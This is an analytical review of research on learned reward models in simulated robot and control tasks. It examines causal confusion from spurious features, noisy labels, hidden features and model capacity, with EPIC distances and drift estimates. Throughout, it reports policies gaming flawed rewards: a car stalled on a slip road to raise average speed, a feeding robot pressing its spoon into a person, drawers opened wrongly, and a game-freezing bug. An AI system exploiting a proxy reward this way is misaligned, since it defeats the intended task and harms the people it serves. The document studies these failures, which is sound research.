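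Removing the spurious features from Feeding did not help, which Tien and colleagues attribute to the error with the spoon's offset. The removal may also have deleted some useful information. Their list of spurious features includes the spoon's absolute position, but their formula for the true reward uses that position alongside the spoon's previous one.

### Measuring the error and the drift

Training a policy to evaluate a reward model takes a lot of compute and can miss errors. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers A to B and B to C, and a reward model that ranks A first but C above B. The policy still goes to A, so the error doesn't show until A becomes unreachable and the policy chooses C. Their EPIC distance compares the learned reward function directly with the true one, without training a policy.

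The calculation has two stages. The first removes any potential shaping. It replaces the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here γ is the discount factor, and E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, each drawn independently. Suppose we add the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, where Φ is any function of the state, and let m be the average of Φ. The three terms in the average then change by γ²m − γΦ(s′), −γm + Φ(s), and −γ²m + γm. The parts involving m cancel, leaving Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), which cancels the added shaping.

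The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Two rewards that rise and fall together in proportion have a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and exactly opposed rewards have a distance of 1. The formula ρ = 1 − 2D² converts a reported distance D to a correlation ρ.

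Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, identified a weakness in EPIC's first stage. It draws states independently, so it can require a reward model to score impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has no training data for such transitions, so its scores for them may be arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could plausibly occur. For learned rewards in simulations of navigation and of a robot arm, DARD predicted policy performance considerably better than EPIC did.

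The objection applies only partly to the robot study. Its reward models score only the state and action, so the next state, S′, drops out of the formula. The average still pairs real states with independently drawn actions, and some of those pairs may not appear in the reward models' training data.

To measure how far a policy had moved from the training data, Tien and colleagues estimated the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. The divergence from distribution q to distribution p is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over samples from q, and it is zero when the two are identical. Neither distribution had a known formula, so the team trained a second network, a *discriminator*, to identify the source of each observation-action pair. The pairs came from 50 trajectories in the reward-learning data and 50 from the finished policy.

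A well-trained discriminator can estimate the missing ratio. With equal samples from both sources, its log-odds that x came from the policy should equal ln(q(x)/p(x)). The average log-odds on the policy's data therefore estimates the divergence in one direction, and the negative of the average on the training data estimates it in the other. Tien and colleagues report the sum of the two estimates.

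A sum of 4.7 means average log-odds of about 2.4 in favour of the correct source, or a probability of roughly 0.91. A sum of 45.7, the largest value in the tests discussed here, means odds of several billion to one. A hundred trajectories can't justify such long odds, so a value that large mainly shows that the two sets are very easy to tell apart.

In Reacher, spurious features greatly increased the policy's drift from the training data. In Itch Scratching, the estimated drift was 18.7 with these features and 8.6 without them. In Feeding, it was lower with them (4.7) than without them (7.0), which fits the finding that removing them did not help. Some drift is harmless, since an excellent policy would differ from training data full of random actions. The estimate therefore shows where the reward model has little training data, but not whether its scores there are wrong.

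### Noisy labels

The labels so far contained no mistakes. To imitate real people, Tien and colleagues changed the probability of preferring trajectory B to

P(B preferred to A) = σ(β(G_B − G_A)),

where G is the total true reward of a trajectory, optionally with less weight on its earlier steps. When β is infinite, the labeller always chooses the better trajectory. The *stochastic* labeller has β = 1, which is the standard Bradley-Terry model, and the *myopic* labeller is the short-sighted one described earlier. A third simulated labeller gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the gap in reward. A fourth skips any pair in which both trajectories fall below a threshold.

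Reward models trained on noisy labels from the stochastic and skipping labellers had high test accuracy, at least matching models trained on perfect labels, but they produced far worse policies. Some models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behaviour than others that had less data and an accuracy of 0.985.

The stochastic labeller got only 2.7% of the labels wrong in the medium dataset and 2.9% in the large one. A three-point gap in reward is enough for it to be right 95% of the time, so the errors must fall mostly on pairs that are nearly tied. Even so, adding data seemed to hurt when the labels were noisy, although more data should normally average out independent mistakes. Tien and colleagues suggest that extra noisy data can hurt when the trajectories lack diversity. With three seeds, the result could also be due to chance.

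The skipping labeller never gives a wrong answer and only leaves out comparisons between two poor trajectories. This suggests that a reward model needs to be trained to distinguish bad behaviour from worse behaviour. A policy at the start of training behaves badly almost all the time, so it depends on those distinctions to improve.

On the reward-learning distribution for Feeding, the reward trained on stochastic labels had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than the one trained on perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but on the states visited during reinforcement learning it had a larger one (0.164 against 0.130). Test accuracy can't reveal this reversal. Tien and colleagues conclude that the reward trained on stochastic labels resembles the true one on familiar states but generalises worse.

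The direction of the differences supports that conclusion, but the differences are small. Converted into correlations, all four distances lie between about 0.95 and 0.97, and the table averages three seeds without giving their spread. A reward can correlate at about 0.95 with the true one, even on the states the policy visited, and still lead to a large loss. This is possible because a correlation averages over many states, while a policy can exploit a few that are scored inaccurately.

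The discriminator's estimates of drift were mostly higher with stochastic labels than with perfect ones. In Feeding with spurious features, drift rose from 4.7 to 13.2. It also rose in Feeding without those features and in Reacher with the medium dataset, but it fell slightly in Reacher with the large dataset.

### Hidden and complex causal features

In another version of Feeding, Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the inputs. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, because careful movement of the spoon is enough. A policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model had all the causal features, but 4.0% of the time when the food was hidden. With the food hidden, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

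Saliency maps showed that the reward model had put more weight on the causal features still in its input, such as part of the distance to the mouth, and also on a joint angle unrelated to the true reward. This is the omitted-variable problem described earlier. The EPIC distance clearly indicated a problem even before any reinforcement learning. On the reward-learning distribution, it was 0.684, compared with 0.165 for the reward model that had information about the food. A distance of 0.684 means a correlation of only 0.06 with the true reward. The drift estimates were 45.7 without information about the food and 4.7 with it.

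The 97.3% success rate is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the Feeding policy succeeded 60.3% of the time, also with every causal feature visible. The true rewards were 126.1 and −27.4, respectively. Tien and colleagues do not explain the difference. The drop from 97.3% to 4.0% still shows the effect of hiding the food, but the 97.3% result makes Feeding a weaker example of failure under good conditions. An unreported change in the set-up, or variation between runs, may be enough for the policy to succeed.

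Itch Scratching failed for a different reason: the reward model had every causal feature but could not use them properly. A movement counts as a scratch only if the tool touches the right area, the point of contact has moved far enough since the previous step, and the force stays below a limit. Adding data, enlarging the network and removing spurious inputs each failed to produce a policy that could scratch successfully. When Tien and colleagues added an input, "scratched", that indicates whether a scratch has just occurred, performance improved greatly and the drift estimate fell from 15.6 to 8.6.

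Their explanation is that the network tends to learn simple correlations that hold throughout a trajectory. The true rule combines several variables, each of which matters only in some circumstances, but the saliency map for the failed reward was nearly constant over time. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish it from ordinary underfitting. Itch Scratching had the lowest test accuracy of the three tasks, at 92.8%, and the "scratched" input gives the network the hardest part of the true reward directly. Whatever the reason, the result shows that having the right raw information is not enough.

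### How far the results reach

Programs generated all the study's labels, and its simulated mistakes are simpler than the habits of real people. Its main reward model was tiny by current standards, and three seeds are few for reinforcement learning, where results often vary widely between runs. The choice of data probably matters most. Tien and colleagues expected trajectories of every quality to give good coverage, and for Reacher they found no significant difference when they used trajectories from partly trained policies instead. But neither method deliberately includes overshooting or spinning, the behaviours that would have exposed the errors. Misidentification persisted when they collected new comparisons during training, and a penalty based on the discriminator did not prevent it.

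Other researchers can repeat part of the work using the code and data that Tien, He and colleagues released, which cover Reacher, HalfCheetah and Lunar Lander. The code evaluates each finished policy on 100 new trajectories. The paper lists a learning rate of 0.01 for Reacher's reward model, but the code's example command sets it to 0.0001.

Later research has mostly looked for the same kind of failure in other settings. Chen and colleagues, for example, treat it as "reward confusion" in learning from fixed datasets. The closest parallel to the robot results comes from McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), who also used HalfCheetah in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward model and a policy together, froze the reward model, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The longer the original policy trained between rounds of comparison, the better it became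 and the worse the new policy did. Each setting had ten runs of reward learning and five new policies per run.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the well-trained original policy filled the dataset with good behaviour, so the reward model learned little about how to get from bad behaviour to good. The datasets in the earlier study were designed to contain both, which may be why its HalfCheetah reward was largely correct. A simple true reward evidently doesn't prevent a poor choice of comparisons from doing harm. The harm from the skipping labeller also suggests that the choice of comparisons matters, although McKinney and colleagues found no significant effect of extra training in their small grid environments.

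Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret in the worst case. But for any fixed level of test error, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model to reach that level and still produce a policy with high regret. So the robot results don't depend on a peculiarity of the three simulators, and a developer can't choose a safe accuracy threshold without considering how the data cover the task.

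In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that even the two-part test could miss. They trained a robot policy to open the middle one of several drawers, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Unlike the Reacher policy, which had failed almost completely, this one improved at its task, with success rising by 10.2 percentage points across five training runs. But it also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. When they trained on the simulator's own measure of completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong openings by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error.

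Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, but did little better than chance when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. On a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.850 across all failures and 0.539 on wrong-drawer openings. The overall score is a weighted average, and wrong-drawer openings made up only about 17% of failures before training. The score for the other 83%, which were mostly attempts that made little progress, works out at about 0.91. These easier failures dominated the average, much as comparisons between expert and random movement probably dominated the test pairs in the earlier study.

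According to Luo and colleagues, the robot opened the wrong drawer more often because training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer mostly replaced attempts that achieved nothing and scored very low, so it didn't need to score higher than success. In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube with a decoy nearby. Before training, they used the same rule to predict which of three arrangements would make the robot stack the decoy more often. Stacking of the decoy rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

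The drawer policies also ran on a physical robot, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong openings occurred in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. Success rose after both kinds of training.

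## What happened when the reward model was made larger

Tien and colleagues tested twice whether a larger reward model makes these failures worse, and reached different conclusions. In April 2022 they named spurious features and model capacity as the two causes of causal confusion. By March 2023 they had dropped capacity from their abstract. They got the idea for the test from an experiment that enlarged the policy rather than the reward model.

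### Larger policies under a fixed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxy rewards by hand and trained policies of many sizes on each. The four simulated tasks were driving a few cars among human drivers, adjusting social distancing during a COVID outbreak modelled on Austin, Texas, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid.

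Each proxy gave the right goals the wrong weights, replaced one goal with a different measure, or measured a goal over too small an area. The team varied the width and depth of the network that chooses actions and of the network that estimates future reward. The number of parameters rose by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
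|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
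| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

With the traffic proxy based on average speed, behaviour changed suddenly as policies grew. Small policies merged their car from a slip road onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, policies stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to make room, so average speed rose, but average commute time got worse because the stopped car's passengers were stuck. Pan and colleagues call such a shift a *phase transition*. A developer extrapolating from the smaller policies would not have predicted it.

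Two of the five harmful cases depend heavily on how the true reward is defined. In the COVID case, larger policies tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it includes a political penalty for restrictions that start before the public can see infections rising. In the glucose case, larger policies lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. The true reward was based on the patient's expected cost, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved. In both cases, the larger policies protected health better than the smaller ones did, and many people would call that an improvement.

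In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger policies flew better, survived much longer and scored points by passing checkpoints, so here the extra capacity helped. (Some policies did find a bug that freezes the plane at the start of the level.)

Pan and colleagues also made policies more capable in other ways. With longer training on Riverraid, the true reward rose at first and then fell. This test apparently used the same smooth-movement proxy for which the table shows no harm from size. Finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More accurate information about infections lowered the true reward slightly.

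The reward function stayed fixed in all these experiments. Enlarging a reward model changes that function, which may move it closer to the true reward or further away, and Pan and colleagues' results don't predict which. Their proxies also weren't learned from labels, so causal confusion in the reward could not occur.

### The first test, April 2022

In the first version of their paper, Tien and colleagues gave the reward model a few hand-picked features. For Reacher, they used the distance to the target. For Feeding, they used the distance to the mouth, the number of pieces of food in the mouth, and the number on the floor. For Itch Scratching, they used the distance to the itch and the force applied there. In a second condition, they added ten raw features from the simulator's standard observations, which include positions and joint angles.

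They compared eight reward models. The smallest was linear, two had a single hidden layer of 64 or 128 units, and five had two hidden layers, ranging from 64×64 to 256×256. With Feeding's 13 inputs, the linear model has 14 parameters and the largest network has about 70,000. Each model learned from 2,000 error-free comparisons. For each size, they ran reinforcement learning with three random seeds and measured true reward and task success over 100 new trajectories.

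With the raw features included, success and true reward tended to fall as the reward model grew. Models with only the hand-picked features did better, and size made less difference to them. Tien and colleagues argued that the extra capacity gave the network more ways to infer a wrong reward, which the policy could then exploit, rather than helping it interpret the raw features. They acknowledged that this went against the usual belief that larger models generalise better, and predicted that reward hacking would probably increase as models grew. In a 2022 ICML workshop abstract, they again described learned rewards as "highly sensitive and non-robust" to spurious features and to increasing capacity.

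The experiment was too weak to support such a broad claim. Reward misidentification requires low test error, but the discussion of capacity does not include each of the eight models' accuracy on held-out labels. If the larger models were less accurate, they may simply have overfitted to peculiarities of the 2,000 training comparisons. The three seeds also seem to have been used only for reinforcement learning, with one reward network trained per size. If so, an unlucky initialisation of one network could be mistaken for an effect of its size.

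The choice of inputs favoured small models too. In Reacher, a model that receives the distance to the target as an input needs only a negative weight on it to capture the main part of the true reward. In Feeding, the true reward also depends largely on distance and food, which the hand-picked features measure directly. Because a small model could already represent almost all of the true reward, more capacity could add little, but it could still make the learned reward worse.

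All eight models had the same regularisation penalties, which keep a model's weights small. One was an L1 penalty, which pushes a weight towards zero equally hard whatever its size and can therefore make it exactly zero. In the linear model, each input has a single weight, so setting that weight to zero removes the input. In the largest network, each input feeds 256 units, so removing it this way requires setting 256 weights to zero. A penalty that removes a useless feature from the linear model may therefore leave it in the network.

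Comparing the two feature conditions is more informative, because it shows whether the effect of size depends on the raw features. If spurious features cause the harm, larger models should do worse mainly when those features are available, and this is roughly what happened. But overfitting would produce much the same pattern, since ten extra inputs also give a network more ways to fit noise in the data. Causal confusion also doesn't easily explain the smaller decline with hand-picked features alone, because those inputs were all relevant to the task.

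The linear models were already causally confused, so capacity is not necessary for the failure, and the experiment with larger models could have shown at most that capacity makes an existing problem worse. When Tien and colleagues gave linear reward models more raw features, the resulting policies succeeded less often. The Feeding model put a high weight on the force applied to the person, and the robot pressed its spoon against the person's head and torso. In Itch Scratching, the robot pressed the scratching tool against its own base. Successful trajectories in both tasks had involved some contact, while most failures had involved none, so force predicted the labels well. The final version of the paper lists force on the person as a causal feature because the true reward does depend on it, but the linear model wrongly assigned higher reward to greater force.

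### The second test and the softer claim

Tien and colleagues weakened the claim in stages. In their October 2022 revision, they still listed capacity in the abstract, but in the body they said only that more capacity does not necessarily help. In the abstract of the March 2023 version, they named spurious features, noisy labels and hidden causal features as factors that can worsen reward misidentification. They still listed capacity in that version's introduction as a factor they tested, and reported the results in an appendix.

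The new test differed from the old one in almost every respect:

| | April 2022 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 2,000, all far apart in rank | 780, 7,140 or 52,326, including close ones |
| Inputs | Hand-picked features, with or without ten raw ones | A fuller set of causal and spurious features |
| Regularisation | The same for every size | Tuned for each model and dataset size |
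| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight |
| Reward models | Linear up to 256×256 | Include 128×64, 256×256×256 and a four-layer network |
| Conclusion on capacity | Leads to causal confusion | Does not necessarily help |

On the small datasets, policies got worse as the reward model grew. On the largest dataset, performance on Feeding improved steadily, while performance on Reacher rose at first and then fell below its level with the smallest network.

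Tien and colleagues were not surprised by the small-dataset results, since larger networks usually need more data. They also reported that validation accuracy tended to match policy performance. The results look like ordinary overfitting. In Reacher, the 128×64 network has about 10,000 parameters and the 256×256×256 network about 135,000, while the small dataset contains 780 labels from 40 trajectories. A developer could see the problem in the validation accuracy and choose the smaller network. The failures in the main robot experiments were worrying because the usual tests did not detect them.

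The Feeding result contradicts the strong form of the April claim, because larger reward models led to better policies even though the spurious inputs were apparently still present. One likely reason for the improvement is that the reward model now received the spoon's offset from the mouth along three axes instead of the distance. To score a position correctly, it had to combine the three offsets into a distance, which a linear model cannot do. Extra capacity could help with that if there was enough data to learn the right combination.

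The rise and fall in performance on Reacher is the only result here that could support the original claim without data being obviously scarce, but it is still difficult to interpret. With the standard 128×64 reward model and the same dataset, the policy succeeded only 10% of the time. Unless some middle size did far better, the changes occurred among policies that mostly failed. Tien and colleagues also don't say whether validation accuracy fell along with performance on Reacher.

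### The EPIC comparison

The best evidence that capacity can increase causal confusion is a direct comparison of two reward models with the true reward. Tien and colleagues measured each model's EPIC distance from the true reward, first on the states in the reward-learning data and then on the states seen during policy training. The correlations in brackets come from the formula given earlier.

| Reward model | Distance on reward-learning states | Distance on policy states |
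|---|---|---|
| 128×64 | 0.233 (correlation 0.89) | 0.598 (correlation 0.28) |
| 256×256×256 | 0.210 (correlation 0.91) | 0.707 (correlation 0.00) |

The larger network was slightly closer to the true reward on the reward-learning states but much further from it on the policy states, where its scores were essentially unrelated to the true reward. Tien and colleagues conclude that the extra capacity helped the model fit the true reward more closely where it had data but made it generalise worse to the states that matter for the policy.

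Tien and colleagues found the same reversal with noisy labels in Feeding, but there the two distances on policy states differed by only 0.034, compared with 0.109 here. The reversal here is also harder to explain by overfitting than the small-dataset results are, because an overfitted network would normally do worse on new data similar to its training data. This assumes that the first column includes trajectories the networks had not trained on. Tien and colleagues describe the column as the distribution of states seen during reward learning, which may mean the training trajectories themselves. If so, a closer match there could be partly a symptom of overfitting.

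Another problem with the policy column is that each reward model produces its own policy, and the two policies visit different states. If Tien and colleagues measured each model on its own policy's states, the larger model may have been tested on more unusual behaviour. The gap between 0.598 and 0.707 would then reflect differences in the states visited as well as in the reward functions. Scoring both models on the same states would separate the two effects.

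The comparison also covers only one pair of networks, and the table omits the task and the spread across seeds. The results probably aren't from the standard Feeding experiment, in which the usual reward model had a distance of 0.165 on the reward-learning states. The reversal may therefore come from Reacher, where the largest networks did badly, and may not hold in Feeding, where larger networks helped.

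Both networks failed badly on the policy states. The smaller one's correlation with the true reward dropped from 0.89 to 0.28 and the larger one's from 0.91 to zero, so choosing the smaller network would have avoided only part of the damage. The distances are also not enough to tell which features caused it. A larger network might rely more on joint speed, or it might combine the causal features in a way that fails outside the training data. Repeating the comparison without the spurious inputs would help distinguish these explanations, since the reversal should shrink if those inputs are responsible.

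The estimates of how far the policy drifted from the training data give weaker support. A larger reward model raised the estimate in three of four comparisons. In one set, the estimate rose from 25.4 to 32.8 in Feeding but fell from 64.2 to 57.7 in Reacher. In the other set, it rose in both tasks, from 4.7 to 9.9 in Feeding and from 22.2 to 88.9 in Reacher. But values in the tens are unreliable, as explained earlier, so the differences between them mean little.

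The Feeding pair with the low values may even count against the claim. Its figure of 4.7 matches the one reported elsewhere for the standard Feeding reward model, so the pair probably comes from the largest dataset. If it does, drift doubled on a task where larger reward models produced better policies, and some of the extra drift would be the harmless kind that comes with improvement.

### Why the conclusion may have changed

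Tien and colleagues don't explain why they softened the claim. Tuning plausibly removed part of the effect. With fixed settings, the larger networks may have had too little regularisation or trained badly for other reasons, and tuning each size separately would correct some of that. The decline would then persist mainly where there was too little data for any setting to work well, as on the small datasets.

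However, tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Reacher's performance still fell at the largest sizes. Tien and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on held-out validation data, which resemble the training data. This can reduce ordinary overfitting, but it doesn't test how a reward model behaves on the states the policy visits. In the EPIC comparison, a developer who could measure only the first column would have picked the larger network.

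The way the team chose pairs may matter as much as the tuning. For the first test, they kept a pair only if its two trajectories were more than 60 places apart when ranked by true reward. They expected this to make the important differences easier to see, and they worried that close pairs would lead the network to separate them by unimportant features. But the rule probably also removed evidence against spurious features. In the same version of the paper, their experiments on data collection used 120 trajectories with six levels of random action. If the capacity test used a similar set, every pair matched a trajectory from the better half with one from the worse half. Only about 1,800 pairs would have met the rule, so the 2,000 labels would have included repeats.

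With pairs that far apart, almost any feature that tracks the amount of random movement will predict the label, so a large network can fit the data equally well with many different functions. Close pairs are harder to predict correctly, but a spurious feature is also most likely to conflict with the true reward on those pairs. The final version included close pairs, and its largest dataset had 26 times as many labels as the first test. Either change could have made extra capacity less harmful, regardless of the tuning's effect.

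Feeding improved with size in the second test, so the first result doesn't hold in general. The second test doesn't show that the first result was wrong, though, because so many conditions changed together. The April prediction about ever-larger models also went far beyond the evidence, which came from networks with at most about 70,000 parameters and 2,000 labels. The final wording, that more capacity does not necessarily help, fits both sets of results.

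A brief literature search found no repeat of the capacity test published between 2024 and 2026. Researchers have varied the size of language reward models, but with different data and measures. Later papers, such as those by Chen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, address spurious features instead.

Repeating the test would take little compute by current standards, since even a four-layer network with 256 units per layer has only about 200,000 parameters for Reacher. Training several reward networks of each size, with and without the eight spurious inputs, and scoring them on the same policy states would address most of the doubts about the original results.

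## Why more capacity could raise the risk or lower it

Nobody seems to have repeated the robot test, so the best evidence on how model size affects causal confusion comes from simpler settings. Researchers have varied the size of image classifiers, worked out exactly how linear models behave, and trained larger networks to imitate people. The results suggest several mechanisms, some of which would make larger models more prone to causal confusion and some less.

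### Memorising the exceptions

The best-known evidence that larger models can raise the risk comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They used two image datasets, each with an obvious spurious feature. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appear in front of water. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. The team divided each dataset into four groups by label and spurious feature, then recorded the *worst-group error*, which is the highest error rate among the four groups. The group with the highest error usually consists of exceptions to the correlation, such as waterbirds on land.

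Because exceptions are rare, Sagawa and colleagues trained with a reweighted loss that makes all four groups count equally. They compared small models with *overparameterised* ones, which have more than enough parameters to fit every training example. They also tested synthetic data that they had designed to behave in the same way. Larger models had lower average error but higher worst-group error:

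| Dataset | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, overparameterised models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | About 55% |

A small network can't fit every example. The reweighted loss penalises mistakes on the exceptions heavily, so training leads the network to a feature that works in all four groups, which in Waterbirds is the bird itself. A large network can reach zero training error either by classifying by the bird and memorising the examples where the bird is unclear, or by classifying by the background and memorising the exceptions. Training error therefore doesn't determine which solution it learns. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training then tends towards the solution that requires memorising fewer examples. If that solution uses the background, the network will fail on new exceptions,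 because memorising one waterbird on land does not help it recognise the next.

The synthetic data allow an estimate of how many examples a model must memorise if it relies on the causal inputs or on the spurious ones. The dataset has 3,000 examples, each with 100 inputs of each kind. The spurious inputs point to the wrong label in 10% of examples, but they are so precise that a rule based on them fails only on those 300. The causal inputs are much noisier. Averaging them gives the right label about 84% of the time, which leaves roughly 480 examples to memorise. If the spurious inputs were wrong in half the examples, the spurious rule would leave 1,500 to memorise, more than the causal rule would.

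Larger models had a higher worst-group error in these simulations only when exceptions were rare enough and the spurious inputs were informative enough relative to the causal ones. When the groups were perfectly balanced, overparameterised models had a lower worst-group error than any small model. An overparameterised model also did best when the team replaced the spurious inputs with pure noise, which is good evidence that the harm came from the spurious feature and not from size alone.

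### The linear analysis

Sagawa and colleagues then proved a version of this explanation for a linear classifier. Each example has one causal number, one spurious number and N noise numbers. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights therefore changes that example's score and hardly affects the others. The classifier memorises examples this way, and N sets its capacity to do so.

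Once N is large enough for the classifier to fit everything, training converges to the same direction as the weights w that minimise

‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · vᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where vᵢ is the whole input and yᵢ is the label, either +1 or −1. Each memorised example adds to ‖w‖², so the smallest solution tends to memorise little.

Let n be the number of examples, m the number of exceptions, and s the typical squared length of a noise vector. A classifier that ignores the causal feature has to memorise only the exceptions, and the proof constructs one with ‖w‖² at most c₁ + c₂m/s. A classifier that ignores the spurious feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all the examples, because the causal feature is noisy, so its ‖w‖² is at least c₃n/s. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ do not depend on n. When m is a tiny fraction of n, the classifier that ignores the causal feature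 has the smaller ‖w‖².

The full theorem also covers classifiers that use both features. It shows that if at most one example in 2,001 is an exception and the spurious feature is precise enough, a sufficiently overparameterised model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. Without noise inputs, reweighted training can keep that error below one quarter. Exceptions that rare are extreme, but the simulations show the same pattern when one example in ten is an exception.

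Reweighting fails in the large model because the constraint applies to every example whatever its weight. Discarding examples from the larger groups works better because it reduces n, and so reduces the memorisation that the causal solution requires. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the data, with equal numbers from each group. A large model trained on this subset had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 11.3% and 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data. With balanced subsets, extra capacity lowered both kinds of error.

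### Ordinary training and pretrained models

Developers rarely know which pairs are exceptions, so they usually train reward models on the average loss rather than a reweighted one. When Sagawa and colleagues trained their classifiers on the average loss, worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Small models did badly too, because rare exceptions barely affect the average loss. The finding that larger models have higher worst-group error therefore depends on comparing them with small models that reweighting had already improved.

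Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested ordinary training more widely. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of the language model BERT, with and without pretraining. They used tasks from Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Larger models did not do worse on the worst group. Pretrained models did steadily better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI as size increased. On Waterbirds, the 152-layer version of one image network had about 18% less worst-group error than the 18-layer version. Size made little difference on CelebA or in models trained from scratch.

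One explanation is that a large pretrained network already represents the causal feature well, so the new training only has to give that feature enough weight. For example, a network that has seen many photographs may already recognise birds on any background. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation, and left the role of pretraining to later work. Larger and smaller pretrained networks also differ in what they have learned from the earlier data, so the improvement can't be attributed to capacity alone.

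The robot reward models had no pretraining, so the flat results apply more closely to them. Language reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, which gives more reason to expect size to help.

### Regularisation and simple features

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied ordinary training mathematically. They measure reliance on a spurious feature by changing the causal part of an example. Suppose a model has learned to tell boats from trucks, and someone pastes an unrelated vehicle over the boat in a photograph. If the model's output still correlates with the original label, the background must be responsible. Writing x for the causal part, z for the spurious part and g for the label, the measure is

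C = Cov(f(x̃, z), g),

where f is the model and x̃ is the causal part of an unrelated example. A model that ignores z has C = 0.

Consider linear regression with more examples than inputs, where the label depends only on x plus some noise. With no penalty on the weights, C is zero on average. Adding a ridge penalty, which charges for the squares of the weights, makes the model rely on z. Their formula gives the following values for a simple case in which x and z each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the true weights are 1 on x and 0 on z:

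| Effective penalty | Weight on x | Weight on z | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The penalty favours small weights on both features over a large weight on one. A very strong penalty shrinks the whole output, so C falls again in the last row, but the model there is not less confused. Its weights are almost equal, and the spurious feature has its largest share of the total weight. For a reward model, this share matters more than C, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour scores highest.

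Bombari and Mondelli also prove a trade-off between avoiding the spurious feature and minimising ordinary test loss. If the causal inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and there are enough examples for each input, the penalty that minimises test loss lies in the range where C is positive and still rising. The spurious feature lowers test loss because it carries some information about the label on data similar to the training set. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out examples will therefore choose a model with some spurious dependence.

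The tuning in the second robot test may therefore have left some reliance on spurious inputs, or even increased it. But the theorem covers only linear regression, and it compares penalties rather than network sizes. In Sagawa and colleagues' reweighted experiments, by contrast, a strong penalty kept large models from memorising all their training data and lowered their worst-group error, although a small model still did best on CelebA and the synthetic data.

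The theory also describes which spurious features are easiest to learn. The upper bound on C rises as more of the spurious feature's variation lies along a single direction and as the feature becomes easier to predict from the causal one. A blue background is easy to learn because many pixels change together, so small weights on all of them add up to a large effect. Bombari and Mondelli processed the backgrounds in 10,000 images of boats and trucks to spread their variation more evenly. The more evenly they spread it, the less the models relied on the background.

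To study overparameterisation, they used a model that passes its inputs through a fixed random layer and trains only the final weights. When the number of trained weights p is much larger than the number of examples n, the model gives almost the same outputs as linear regression with the penalty

λ̃ = (2d/n)·κ + (2d/p)·λ/μ².

There are d causal and d spurious inputs, λ is the penalty the developer chose, and κ and μ depend on the activation function, which makes the random layer nonlinear. The first term remains even when λ is zero, so a very wide model behaves as if it had a penalty and relies on spurious features where plain linear regression would not. With d = 400, n = 2,000 and the common tanh activation, this hidden penalty was about 0.05 and C was clearly positive. With a nearly linear activation, the penalty was about 0.005 and C was close to zero.

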